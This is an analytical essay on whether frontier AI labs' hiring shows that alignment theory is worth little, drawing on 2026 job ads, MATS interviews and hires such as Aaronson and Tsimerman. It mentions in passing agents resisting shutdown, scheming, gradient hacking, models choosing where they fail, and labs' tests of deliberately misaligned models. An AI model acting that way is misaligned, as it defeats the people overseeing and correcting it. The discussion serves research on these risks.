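# Whether frontier AI labs' hiring shows what alignment theory is worth

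## The argument from hiring and the terms it needs

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, here mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three employ people to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Most of them train, test and inspect AI models, or write the software for doing so. Few work on alignment theory, which looks for definitions, proofs or general models of how alignment could succeed. Some observers treat this hiring pattern as evidence that theory matters little, since the companies closest to the problem could afford to hire theorists and mostly don't. Others think the pattern has causes largely unrelated to theory's value.

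People often infer a company's thinking from its recruitment. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, did this with the open roles at the leading labs. A posting for a camera engineer suggests a device with a camera, and a cluster of robotics roles suggests ambitions beyond chatbots. Denain and Hutcheson inferred plans from jobs that the labs advertised. The argument that alignment theory lacks worth because labs don't advertise jobs in it requires a bigger step, since a company can have many reasons for not advertising a post.

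### The premises

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The labs want aligned models.
2. The labs know the work well enough to tell which research would help.
3. The labs can afford to hire anyone they want.
4. The labs hire few theorists.
5. Therefore, theory is worth little for alignment.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises without the further assumption that a company which wants a result, knows what produces it and can pay for it will buy it roughly in proportion to its worth. "What a firm's demand for researchers reveals about their value" discusses that assumption.

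"What the labs hire for" tests premise 4 against the labs' own advertisements and appointments. "Hiring choices as the judgement of informed insiders" discusses premise 2, and "Incentives, culture and short horizons inside the labs" discusses premise 1. Premise 3 looks the safest of the four, since *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, an essay on researchers leaving universities, describes the salaries for AI talent as astronomical. But a lab cannot use high salaries to hire a theorist who never applies, or one whose ability its recruiters fail to see. "Which candidates reach a job offer" covers those cases. "What employers and funders outside the labs choose" checks the whole argument against the choices of bodies with different motives.

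### What "aligned" means in the first premise

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives the common definition of alignment as the problem of ensuring that AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions or values. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that much current research uses a narrower definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists still don't know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. According to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

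The meaning of "alignment" affects the argument from hiring. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) separate three ideals that are all called alignment. Under task reliability, a system is aligned if it does what its developers or users want. Under social judiciousness, it is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable trends in society. Under takeover avoidance, it is misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world. The fear is that a future system will hide its aims until people can no longer stop it.

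Work toward one ideal can set back another. A model that makes fewer things up spreads less misinformation, which improves social judiciousness. Someone who worries about takeover may object to the change, because it makes a possibly hostile system more competent.

A lab with paying customers clearly wants its AI to do tasks reliably. It is much less clear whether the lab wants to avoid AI takeover enough to pay for research on it, and much of alignment theory is about takeover. Jha and colleagues trace the phrase "AI alignment" to research of that kind, around 2016. So premise 1 can be true in one sense of "aligned" while the conclusion is about another, and in that case the argument fails no matter how many theorists labs hire.

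### Theory, experiment and the work in between

Empirical alignment research studies alignment by training, testing or inspecting actual models. Alignment theory is the search for definitions, proofs or general models without relying mainly on experiments. Großmann cites two results on one problem that illustrate the difference. Developers train models against a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what they actually want. Skalse and colleagues (2022) proved that optimizing a proxy can reduce the true reward unless strong conditions hold. Gao and colleagues (2023) optimized a proxy with increasing intensity, measured the outcome against a gold standard, and found that performance first rose and then fell. The proof covers every system that meets its assumptions, but it doesn't give the point at which a particular model will start to go wrong. Gao and colleagues located that point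 for the models they tested, but their experiment doesn't establish whether other models behave the same way.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty of alignment to the lack of a general theory that would precisely describe the relation between a proxy and the true objective and yield useful guarantees. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) is an example of what such theory can look like. It treats alignment as agreement between people and AI agents, and uses complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, to examine when agreement is feasible.

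Agent foundations is the branch of alignment theory that studies idealized agents and their goals, beliefs and decisions. One example is the shutdown problem. An agent that single-mindedly pursues a goal has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it will not reach the goal once it is off. If its designers reward it for being off, it has a reason to get itself switched off. Theorists look for a goal or decision rule that gives the agent neither reason. They can do this work without a language model, which is its appeal but also what critics object to.

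Plenty of work fits neither description. A clear example is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit outside the labs. The paper estimates the average output of a simple neural network over random inputs. The usual method is to run many sample inputs through the network and average the results. Wu and colleagues instead track the statistics of the network's internal activity (means, covariances and higher-order terms) from layer to layer, without running any sample inputs.

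For a network of width *n* and a mean squared error of order *ε*², sampling takes time of order *n*²/*ε*². The best of the new algorithms provably takes time of order *n*/*ε*² if *ε* is small enough. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the group's method beat sampling at computing budgets that spanned seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of over 100. The proofs assume polynomial activation functions (the rule by which each unit transforms its input), but the experiments mostly used a different and more common kind, so the proofs don't cover most of the experiments. The group's motive is safety, since a method of this sort might help to train away catastrophic behaviour too rare for sampling to catch. But the networks tested were much smaller than a frontier model and had random rather than trained weights.

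Any count of alignment theorists depends on where the counter draws the line between theory and experiment. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, a guide for applicants from the British government's AI Security Institute, arranges its topics roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, which seems more accurate than a division into two camps. The training programme MATS also sorts people in a way that doesn't follow that division. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), based on 31 interviews, yams, Jones and colleagues (the first is a forum handle) describe three types. Iterators are strong experimenters, Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory with experiment, and Amplifiers multiply other people's work by managing and communicating. Most Connectors are not purely theoretical and can design and run experiments themselves. A lab that wants few Connectors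 therefore probably wants even fewer pure theorists, but a lab that hires a Connector has not necessarily hired a theorist.

### Worth what, and to whom

"Theory is worth little" is also ambiguous, because it may be about theory as a whole or about one agenda. One commenter on the forum post *PSA* (2026), which is about how few people work directly on aligning superintelligent AI, argues that theoretical work is in a slump because it is hard to see how it fits large language models. Another replies that ARC's work fits well enough, since ARC would apply its methods to those models. Both could be right about different agendas. So if a lab turns down a specialist in idealized agents, that doesn't show what the lab thinks of learning theory.

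The claim may be about present models or about much more capable ones. UK AISI's research agenda contains an example where the difference matters. Learning theory can sometimes guarantee that a system succeeds in all but a small fraction *ε* of cases, and the standard theory treats the failures as randomly scattered. A sufficiently advanced model might choose where it fails. A low enough failure rate may be all that the developer of a present-day chatbot needs, but the same *ε* could be enough for a disaster if the model chooses its failures. The theory that would rule this out is of little use for current products.

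The argument also needs a distinction between total and marginal value. Another commenter under *PSA* suggests picturing the total value of theory or experiment by imagining that its cost rises without limit and asking whether the final product is still possible. The commenter argues that an atomic bomb would have cost perhaps 10 to 100 times as much without affordable experiments, but that no realistic budget would have produced one by trial and error without theory. Others in the thread dispute the history. Marginal value is what one more researcher of a given kind would add, given those already at work. A bomb project could depend entirely on theory and still, in a given month, gain more from another machinist than from another theorist.

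Marginal values also change over time. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that demand strongly favoured Iterators. Yet most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. This forecast comes from interested parties and may be wrong, but it shows that employers can prefer experimenters today without believing that conceptual work is worthless.

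Finally, the value may be to the firm or to the world. A published proof helps the lab that paid for it, its rivals, and everyone who would suffer from a badly aligned system. The private return is the firm's share of that benefit, which may be small for a theorem.

A firm's hiring is most direct evidence of the marginal value of a researcher to that firm, for models it will build fairly soon. People who cite the hiring pattern usually want to draw a conclusion about the total value of theory to the world, for models much more capable than those. The two values may be correlated, but anyone who draws that conclusion has to argue that they are.

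### How far an observation should move an opinion

Even weak evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much. It is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. We can start with even odds between two crude hypotheses, that alignment theory is valuable and that it is worthless.

Suppose there are 200 equally likely possible worlds, and alignment theory is valuable in 100 of them and worthless in the other 100. Suppose also that the hiring pattern has probability 0.95 if theory is worthless and 0.1 if it is valuable. (The first figure is below 1 because a lab might hire theorists anyway, for prestige or as a hedge.) The pattern then appears in 95 of the worthless-theory worlds and 10 of the others. Theory is valuable in 10 of those 105 worlds, so seeing the pattern lowers the probability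 that theory is valuable from 50% to about 10%. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.1, or 9.5, in favor of theory being worthless.

The second figure might instead be 0.8, on the view that labs would probably hire this way even if theory were valuable. The pattern then appears in 95 worlds where theory isn't valuable and 80 where it is, so theory is valuable in 80 out of 175, or about 46%. The ratio is roughly 1.2, so the observation barely changes the probability that theory is valuable.

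The first figure matters far less. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.85 raises the result only from 10% to 10.5%. The dispute is therefore almost entirely about how likely the labs would be to hire as they do if theory were valuable. Anyone who regards the hiring pattern as near proof has assumed, often without saying so, that this probability is close to zero.

### Five explanations

How likely it is depends on what else could produce the pattern. One explanation accepts the argument's conclusion and four do not.

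- On the low-value explanation, labs hire few theorists because theory does little for alignment.
- On the capture explanation, theory is valuable, but a firm keeps too little of the benefit to pay for it.
- On the bottleneck explanation, theory is valuable, but at the present mix of staff another experimenter adds more.
- On the bias explanation, theory is valuable, but incentives, culture or short horizons lead labs to underrate it.
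- On the supply explanation, theory is valuable, but few suitable theorists apply, labs fail to recognize them, or they fail the labs' tests.

Each has some support. The commenter who sees theory in a slump makes a serious case for low value. General intelligence came from computing power, data and trial and error rather than the deep insight into intelligence that many people once expected it to require, and alignment may go the same way. OpenAI's funding of outside research gives some support to capture. UK AISI reports that £5.6m of a £27m alignment fund, whose projects include mathematics and learning theory, comes from the company. A firm might well help fund shared research that it would not hire its own staff to do, though it might also just be buying goodwill.

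The MATS interviews of 2024 support two of the others. Safety teams at the labs had a large backlog of experiments, which is a bottleneck. Good Connectors were extremely hard to identify in advance, which is a supply problem. Identifying them usually took weeks of conversation with several experts.

Wentworth (2024) makes the bluntest case for the bias explanation in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He argues that the field rewards visible progress on easy problems, and he imagines a lab chief who hears two safety thinkers and adopts the view friendlier to racing ahead. He concedes that, under his model, the easy problems could still be the right ones to work on. A critical reviewer of the essay thinks much of what Wentworth complains about is sensible attention to problems people can make progress on.

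Several of these explanations can hold at once. A lab can have a backlog of experiments, a release date and few applicants in the same quarter. The figure can therefore be 0.1 only if capture, bottleneck, bias and supply are weak even in combination, whereas it can be 0.8 if some mixture of them is usually strong enough. Low value can also contribute, since a lab may be right that one theoretical agenda won't produce anything useful and too busy to evaluate another.

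## What the labs hire for

The argument from hiring starts from premise 4, that the labs hire few theorists. The public evidence for this is job advertisements, two rounds of interviews by MATS and a handful of well-known appointments. None of it is a count of staff, but the sources agree well enough to establish a pattern, if it is worded carefully.

### The advertisements of 2026

Each of the three labs sought alignment researchers in 2026. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, online in January, covers most of the topics on which the company's Alignment Science team works. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, online in June, is for a single team that develops ways to supervise and correct AI systems. For Google DeepMind, Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, invited applications to the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which Shah leads.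 (AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks.)

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Farquhar and Shah for Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Build and run machine learning experiments, often with other teams | Design and run experiments, train models, build monitoring systems for real use | Research or engineering in any of the team's areas, with a growing share of putting research into practice |
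| Experience | Significant software, machine learning or research engineering; some empirical AI research; some familiarity with safety research | Strong hands-on experience with large models; reinforcement learning, evaluation or similar empirical work; strong engineering | No single type, but researchers must be fairly skilled engineers |
| Way of working | Fast collaborative projects in preference to long solo ones | Fast-paced and collaborative, in projects of about three to six months | Self-starters who cope well with uncertainty and put the team first |
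| Interviews | All in the programming language Python | No information | A short screening, then about four interviews; applicants may use AI coding agents in the engineering ones |
| Pay | $315,000–340,000 plus equity | $250,000–445,000 plus equity | No information |

Most of Anthropic's advertisement is about experiments. A new hire might test the company's safety techniques by training language models to subvert them, or write scripts that generate questions for testing a model's reasoning. The seven research topics include AI control, which aims to keep advanced systems harmless in unfamiliar or adversarial situations, and model welfare. Anthropic proposes no project that would end in a proof. It lists Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, as a preferred skill, but doesn't list mathematics as either required or preferred.

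The job still has some connection to theory. One of the sample projects is to run experiments on AI debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question so that a weaker judge can find the truth. Its inventors justified debate partly by an analogy with complexity theory. A successful applicant would test the idea on actual models rather than extend the theory behind it.

Anthropic also includes a general statement that it views AI research as "an empirical science", with as much in common with physics and biology as with traditional computer science. Physics has plenty of theorists, so the comparison alone doesn't exclude them. The preference for "fast-moving collaborative projects" over "extensive solo efforts" probably deters more theorists. Anthropic advertised the same job in London, with the same requirements and a salary of £250,000 to £270,000, but for only two of the topics,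 AI control and stress-testing. Stress-testing involves building deliberately misaligned models to study how misalignment could arise.

OpenAI describes part of the job as "longer-horizon research", though projects typically last three to six months. The researcher would test models for failures such as covert actions and scheming, build systems that monitor what AI agents do, and feed the results back into training. The job calls for judgement about ideas, because OpenAI wants people who can guess which experiments will be informative. It also wants applicants who see safety and usefulness as linked goals.

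One advertisement is thin evidence about a whole company. Even if a fifth of OpenAI's alignment posts were for theorists, a post chosen at random would have an 80% chance of being for someone else. OpenAI's training schemes add a little more evidence. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* describes the projects that OpenAI staff supervise for MATS fellows and places them in "the empirical track": scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), AI control, interpretability and security, among others. OpenAI also opened a five-month Safety Fellowship in 2026. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Funds New AI Safety Program & Talent Pipeline* reports that the company gives priority to "empirically grounded, technically strong work". Trainees are not staff, but labs often recruit from such schemes, so they probably train people for the kind of work they hire for.

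The salaries can't show whether labs pay experimenters more than theorists, because none of these advertisements offers a theorist's salary for comparison.

### Google DeepMind as a partial exception

Google DeepMind leaves more room for conceptual thinkers than Anthropic or OpenAI. Farquhar and Shah write that conceptual arguments about future AI tend to drive their team's work more than they perceive such arguments driving the other two labs' safety work. They give these arguments more weight because, they say, much research on current systems won't carry over to the systems that pose the serious risks. They also admit that this focus has probably made the team late to some useful work on present models.

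Conceptual work in this sense is still quite different from alignment theory. One of Farquhar and Shah's examples is the honeypot evaluation, which tests a model by offering it a tempting opportunity to misbehave. To design a good honeypot, a researcher needs an argument about how a future model might reason, and then needs a model to test with it. The team also typically focuses less on superintelligence than on AI of roughly human "raw intelligence" that speeds up progress through other advantages, such as working faster than people.

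The team does test for conceptual ability. In a hiring post of February 2025, Google DeepMind gave a sample interview question: would an AI assistant "gradient hack" if it learned about its own training process? Gradient hacking means behaving during training in a way that steers how the training changes the model. The question has no correct answer. The interviewers wanted to see how applicants handle confusing, badly specified questions, since most questions in alignment research are like that. They did not expect applicants to have a research agenda for solving the whole problem.

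In the same post, Shah distinguished a "moonshot", which is an attempt at a breakthrough, from a "roofshot", which is simple or obvious work that improves safety significantly if someone foresees the need and executes it well. He saw the team's job as mainly roofshots and expected a steady series of them to achieve more than a moonshot would, in less time. The team planned to hire mostly engineers at first and to balance engineers and scientists more evenly later in 2025.

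By the end of that year the need for engineers had apparently grown. In December 2025 Shah told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that his team had plenty of ideas and that implementing them was the hard part. A single version of Gemini, Google's main AI model, has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once, including speed, languages and following instructions, and a change that improves safety can make any of the others worse. So the team increasingly needed people who wanted to "do the obvious thing and land it" more than people who wanted to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. Shah added that conceptual ability and research taste still mattered, because someone has to design good tests of whether a safety measure works.

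Shah distinguishes implementation from research, which can be experimental or theoretical. By his standard, an experimenter who mainly wants to publish papers would also be at a disadvantage. Some of the apparent preference for experiment over theory may therefore be a preference for engineering over research of any kind. A shortage of engineers doesn't show that experiments are worthless, so hiring that reflects such a shortage doesn't show that theory is worthless either.

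One Google DeepMind advertisement, *Research Scientist, Alignment*, does mention theory explicitly. The listing, which survives as an undated copy on a third-party job site, invites applicants to "conduct empirical, conceptual, or theoretical research" into ways of preventing alignment failures. Its list of relevant expertise includes "foundations of agent models", which is close to agent foundations, and a doctorate in mathematics or physics is an advantage. The job requires no engineering experience.

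The listing is probably several years old. It mostly calls the employer "DeepMind" and describes alignment research there without mentioning the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which had grown out of two earlier teams, Alignment and Scalable Alignment, by February 2025. So the listing is decent evidence that DeepMind once advertised for theorists by name, but not that it still does. If the wording did change, the labs' demand shifted in the same period that language models came to dominate the field and researchers suddenly had far more to experiment on.

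### What lab staff told MATS

Job advertisements use a company's public wording, whereas MATS promised anonymity to the people in the field it asked about what they wanted. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews, each lasting between 30 minutes and two hours, with senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders, policy experts and others, only some of whom worked at labs. They published what they call a distilled consensus and did not count answers, so their results give an order of preference for each type of organization but don't show how large the gaps are or how many people disagreed.

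The labs' safety teams prioritized Iterators, then Amplifiers. Connectors are not on their list, although yams and colleagues rank them second for independent research. Lab interviewees were most excited about experienced Iterators with a strong machine learning background, who could work through the backlog of experiments and design new ones from loosely defined questions. It seems the labs wanted another good research manager more than another conceptual thinker.

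Virtually all roles at the labs had a very high bar for programming skill, partly because many developers "risk drowning" in a codebase as large as those of Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. Almost everything a lab does involves code it wrote itself, and good code saves time for whoever uses it next. A theorist who programs badly would therefore slow colleagues down, even if the theory were excellent.

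Few organizations across the field showed much interest in Connectors, but most would make an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record of influential ideas. When asked whether another "big ideas" person would be useful, one interviewee replied that the ideas "would have to be really good", since many such people don't have very good ones.

The interviews measured only the demand for additional staff, and the labs had already hired Connectors. Of the four examples that yams and colleagues name, Evan Hubinger worked at Anthropic in 2024 and Alex Turner at Google DeepMind. Hubinger had previously worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit most closely associated with agent foundations. At Anthropic he led experiments on models with deliberately hidden misbehaviour.

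MATS Research repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025. John Teichman conducted all 23 interviews and wrote the report, which he describes as a synthesis of impressions and "not a quantitative study". The interviewees were typically team leads, programme leads, founders and hiring managers. They came from funders, think tanks, non-profits, companies and government as well as labs.

Iterators were still the first choice for technical research. The report also describes a division within the labs that the 2024 study does not mention. People in research roles explore and test new ideas about safety, while people in implementation roles build those ideas into production systems without making the model worse at other tasks. Labs fill implementation roles largely with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems, and outsiders have a better chance at research roles. This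 matches what Shah told Wiblin in the same quarter, but Shah may have been one of the report's interviewees, so the two sources may not be fully independent.

In a comment under the report, a member of the MATS team says that labs still want Iterators but are now looking for "something more like a Connector/Iterator", or at least Iterators with exceptional research taste. The comment suggests that demand had begun to shift toward people who combine the two skills, which would be of little help to someone with only the conceptual one.

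The meaning of "Connector" changed between the two studies, which makes them harder to compare. By late 2025, MATS Research was defining Connectors as people who create entirely new research paradigms, which is much rarer than linking theory with experiment. Neither study has a separate category for pure theorists, so readers have to infer the labs' demand for them.

### Theorists at OpenAI

OpenAI has recruited at least two prominent theoretical computer scientists, and announced plans brought it close to a third theorist, a pure mathematician. These three cases are the best-known counterexamples to premise 4, and they differ a good deal.

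Scott Aaronson is the clearest case of a lab hiring someone to do theory. He is a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, known mainly for his work on quantum computing and computational complexity. In 2022 he announced on his blog that he would spend a year at OpenAI working on the theoretical foundations of AI safety, and he stayed for about two. He wanted to know what complexity theory could contribute to getting an AI to do what people want. His best-known project there was a watermark for text. A secret key influences the model's random choices of words, so that the text reads normally but anyone with the key can detect that the model wrote it. The watermark is a practical use of mathematics, but it helps against people who pass off AI text as their own and does little to align the AI.

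Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist known for his work in cryptography and complexity theory, joined OpenAI in 2024. He helped develop deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. This was empirical alignment research, since the group trained models this way and tested them. Whether Barak counts as a theorist or an experimenter therefore depends on whether we classify him by his training or by this project.

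Jacob Tsimerman's case drew the most attention. A professor at the University of Toronto, he won a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in July 2026. At a press conference afterwards, he said he would leave for San Francisco within weeks to work on AI safety at OpenAI, the technology news site BetaKit reported. He considered AI safety the most important question of the time and thought he could best work on it at a machine learning lab. One professor of machine learning compared the appointment to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager", presumably because he doubted that the job would use Tsimerman's strengths.

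Tsimerman apparently intended his work at OpenAI to draw on mathematics. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he argues that mathematicians can help explain how systems of AI agents behave and can prove that such systems won't act in unintended ways. He says the stakes call for "a very high level of assurance". Globes' *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (2026) reports that he wanted to bring the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to AI research while on leave from his university.

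Tsimerman also had a more practical project in mind. Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026) relays his criticism that developers currently try to make a model safe by asking it to be good, checking whether it is, and more or less leaving it at that if it behaves for long enough. He would prefer strict procedures that prevent a model from performing certain operations until some other condition holds. He conceded that this is much easier said than done.

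All these accounts describe what Tsimerman hoped for from the job. It is less clear what OpenAI wanted from him. The job it advertised in June would have suited him badly, because OpenAI's projects on alignment oversight take three to six months, and his proof of the André–Oort conjecture, for which he won the medal, took more than a decade from his first work on it as a doctoral student.

It is unclear whether he ever started work there. At the end of August, mathbabe's *AI Skeptics* (2026) still introduced him as a mathematician who had decided to move to OpenAI's safety team. On September 8, Hemmadi's *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (2026) reported that the mathematician had taken leave to work at OpenAI and would now be scientific director of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). Jackson's *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* reports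 that he founded the institute instead of taking the job. It also reports that MAISI is recruiting dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science and physics, and will cooperate with OpenAI and other labs.

The largest recruitment of alignment theorists announced in the second half of 2026 was by a non-profit outside the labs. Still, OpenAI was willing to take on Tsimerman, which is some evidence that labs have a use for mathematicians. His change of plan might be weak evidence the other way if he decided that an institute would suit theoretical work better, but he could equally have wanted to run something of his own.

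All three men were eminent before OpenAI took an interest in them. The 2024 MATS interviewees said they would make exceptions for people with an outstanding record, and these three look like such exceptions. We can infer little from their cases about the prospects of a good but unknown theorist who has just finished a doctorate.

### What the data leave out

A lab might fill ten posts from one advertisement and none from another, so its advertisements don't show how many people it hired. Anthropic warned applicants in London that they might not hear back unless they were an unusually strong fit.

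Labs can also hire people without advertising. Aaronson and Barak were already well known in the field, and a company that wants a particular person can contact that person directly. According to the late-2025 interviews, organizations rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. If labs recruit theorists mostly by invitation, the advertisements understate how many they hire. But labs also fill many implementation jobs from their existing engineering staff, and outsiders see few of those vacancies either. A tally of advertisements could therefore make the proportion of theorists on a lab's alignment staff look too low or too high.

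Job titles are little help in telling what the labs hire for. Anthropic uses "Research Engineer / Scientist", and Google DeepMind thinks of its roles as "member of technical staff", whether the person leans toward engineering or science. People's work can also differ from what the job advertisement led them to expect. In early 2025, Google DeepMind generally let members of its safety team choose their own topics if they could persuade Shah that a project had a plausible route to making AI safer and find enough collaborators. So someone hired as an engineer could in principle have spent half a year on theory. The reverse also happens, as Barak's career shows.

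Labs also support research by people they don't employ. Over the previous year, about ten members of the same Google DeepMind team had supervised some 50 outside researchers, who produced about 25 papers. Shah wrote that he was more likely to suggest an outside collaboration when a project didn't need to be integrated into the company and didn't draw on a lab's advantages, such as large amounts of computing power and access to the best models. Much alignment theory fits that description. A lab interested in theory could therefore support it for years without employing a theorist.

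Any of the labs may have changed its requirements since these advertisements appeared in January, June and July of 2026. Shah described his team's needs changing markedly within two years.

There appears to be no public headcount of the labs' alignment staff by research method, and people like Barak would make one hard to compile. Even a perfect count would not show whether a low number of theorists reflected the labs' preferences. If five of a lab's 100 alignment researchers were theorists, and theorists also made up 5% of the suitable applicants, the lab would have shown no preference against them.

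### The pattern in exact terms

Premise 4, that the labs hire few theorists, may well be true, but the evidence directly supports a narrower claim about what the labs ask for. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI advertised alignment posts for people who run experiments and write software. Google DeepMind gave more weight to conceptual argument, but it also required its researchers to be fairly skilled engineers. In 2024 and again in late 2025, people interviewed by MATS said demand was mainly for experimenters. OpenAI has made exceptions for very eminent theorists, and it engaged at least one of them specifically to do theory.

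The proportion of theorists among the labs' alignment staff is unknown, and this evidence is consistent with either 2% or 10%. The advertisements support a firmer conclusion about programming than about theory. A theorist who can't program has little chance of getting one of these jobs through an advertisement, while one who programs well could apply for most of them, though probably to do something other than theory.

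## What a firm's demand for researchers reveals about their value

Even if the labs do hire few theorists, the argument from hiring still depends on the unstated assumption that a company that wants a result and can pay for it will buy each ingredient roughly in proportion to its worth. The standard economic account of how firms hire doesn't support that assumption.

### Hiring at the margin

A firm deciding whether to hire one more person compares the value they would add with the value of the resources they would use, such as salary, computing time and a manager's attention. The first few hires of a given kind usually add the most because they take on the most useful work. Later hires add less, and the firm stops hiring when the next person would add less than the resources are worth. If the number of posts is fixed, the firm gives each one to whoever would add the most.

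When a firm stops hiring after five theorists, an outsider can infer that the firm expects a sixth to add less to it than they would cost, or less than the engineer it hired instead. This doesn't show how much the first five add, or how much their work benefits anyone else.

Salaries are no better a guide to researchers' value. If a firm pays five equally good theorists the same salary, that salary is roughly what the fifth is worth to the firm, even if it would have paid ten times as much for the first.

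### A lab with more ideas than it can test

Imagine a lab with five theorists and 95 experimenters. Each theorist produces 24 testable ideas a year, and each experimenter can test one a year. The lab therefore produces 120 ideas a year and tests 95 of them, leaving 25 untested. A sixth theorist would only add 24 more untested ideas, while a 96th experimenter would get one more idea tested, so the lab hires experimenters until it has 120.

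Without its theorists, however, this lab would have nothing to test. Losing one of them would hardly affect it, since the other four would still supply 96 ideas. If it lost two, 23 experimenters would have nothing to do. Someone who looked only at the lab's vacancies would conclude that it didn't need theory.

This example illustrates the bottleneck explanation, and its result could quickly reverse. If AI tools let each experimenter test three ideas a year, the lab could run 285 tests but would still have only 120 ideas. Another experimenter would then add nothing, while a sixth theorist would add 24 tests. The organizations that told MATS in late 2025 that they expected conceptual thinkers to become more valuable anticipated this kind of change.

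The example treats all ideas as equally good. If their quality varies, a sixth theorist could still help by offering better ideas than the worst ones the lab now tests. That may be why the people MATS interviewed in 2024 would make an exception for someone with a record of influential ideas.

Real labs resemble this one in some respects. Their safety teams have had backlogs of experiments, and Google DeepMind's has had more ideas than people to implement them. But experimenters may have come up with many of those ideas themselves. A proof about idealized agents rarely suggests an experiment that a lab could run next month, so a shortage of experimenters doesn't show that the untested ideas came from alignment theory.

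The bottleneck explanation also works better for a lab that stops at five theorists than for a lab that has none. If theory were indispensable, a lab with no theorists should find the first one worth more than their salary, unless it can get the theory it needs free from other people's publications. In that case, the capture explanation applies.

### A theorist worth 10 and an engineer worth 4

In a second invented example, a firm can hire either a theorist or an engineer. The theorist's work would be worth 10 units to the world, and the firm would keep 5% of that. The engineer's work would be worth 4 units, and the firm would keep half. The firm would gain 0.5 units from the theorist and 2 from the engineer, so it hires the engineer. The world gets 4 units instead of 10, even though the firm judged the value of both correctly.

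The firm would have made the same choice if the theorist's work had been worth nothing, or if it had been worth 30, because 5% of 30 is only 1.5. It hires the theorist only if the work is worth more than 40. An observer who knew these percentages could therefore rule out values above 40 but would learn nothing about where the true value lies below that. The hiring decision has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the work being worth 10 and being worth nothing, so it shouldn't change anyone's opinion about which is true.

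The result depends heavily on the 5%. If the firm kept more than 20% of the theorist's benefit, it would hire the theorist. Whatcom Community College's *Positive Externalities and Public Goods*, a textbook chapter, reports that various studies put the original inventor's share of an innovation's benefits at one-third to one-half. At one-third, the theorist would bring the firm 3.3, well above what the engineer would bring. So the capture explanation works only if firms keep a much smaller share of the benefits from theory than of those from ordinary inventions.

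### Why firms underinvest in basic research

Economists have argued since the 1950s that firms keep less of the benefit when research is more basic. "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research", Richard Nelson's 1959 paper, argues that the results of basic research are useful mainly for further research, in directions that nobody can predict. In one of Nelson's examples, Louis Pasteur noticed that chickens accidentally infected with a weak strain of cholera survived and were then immune to a strong one. A firm with a narrow range of products probably can't use whatever turns up, but its competitors may be able to. The payoff can also take so long that a firm worried about surviving the next few years won't wait for it.

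Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three more general reasons to expect a market economy to spend too little on research.

- Research is risky, and a firm can't fully insure against failure, because the insurance would weaken its incentive to succeed.
- The product is information, which is hard to keep. Using it reveals part of it, and employees who change jobs take it with them. It is also hard to sell, since buyers can't judge what it is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay.
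- Information costs no more to produce if a thousand firms use it than if one does. Society gains most when everyone can use it free of charge, but then the producer earns nothing from it.

Arrow expected the shortfall to be greater for more basic research. He imagined tests showing that a certain metal resists heat. A patent might make manufacturers pay to use that property, but it would be much harder to charge an inventor who hears of the result and decides to test related metals. Much of alignment theory would help people the way the test result helps that inventor. A theorem about when training against a proxy goes wrong could guide every developer who trains against one, and its discoverer could hardly charge them all. Arrow concluded that the government, or some other body that doesn't have to make a profit, would need to pay for research.

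Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, still accepted most of his 1959 argument but revised parts of it. He had assumed that nobody could patent the findings of basic research, but by 2006 American patents covered isolated genes and purified proteins. He had also believed that basic researchers take little interest in applications, but most modern science, even at universities, belongs to fields that exist to solve practical problems. Alignment theory is one such field, so a lab might keep more of the theory's value than the 1959 argument implies, perhaps by turning a theoretical idea into a secret training method.

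By 2006 Nelson also thought it was a mistake to see universities merely as a remedy for market failure. They have their own traditions and ways of doing science. If he is right, a lab without theorists may just be leaving theory to institutions better suited to it.

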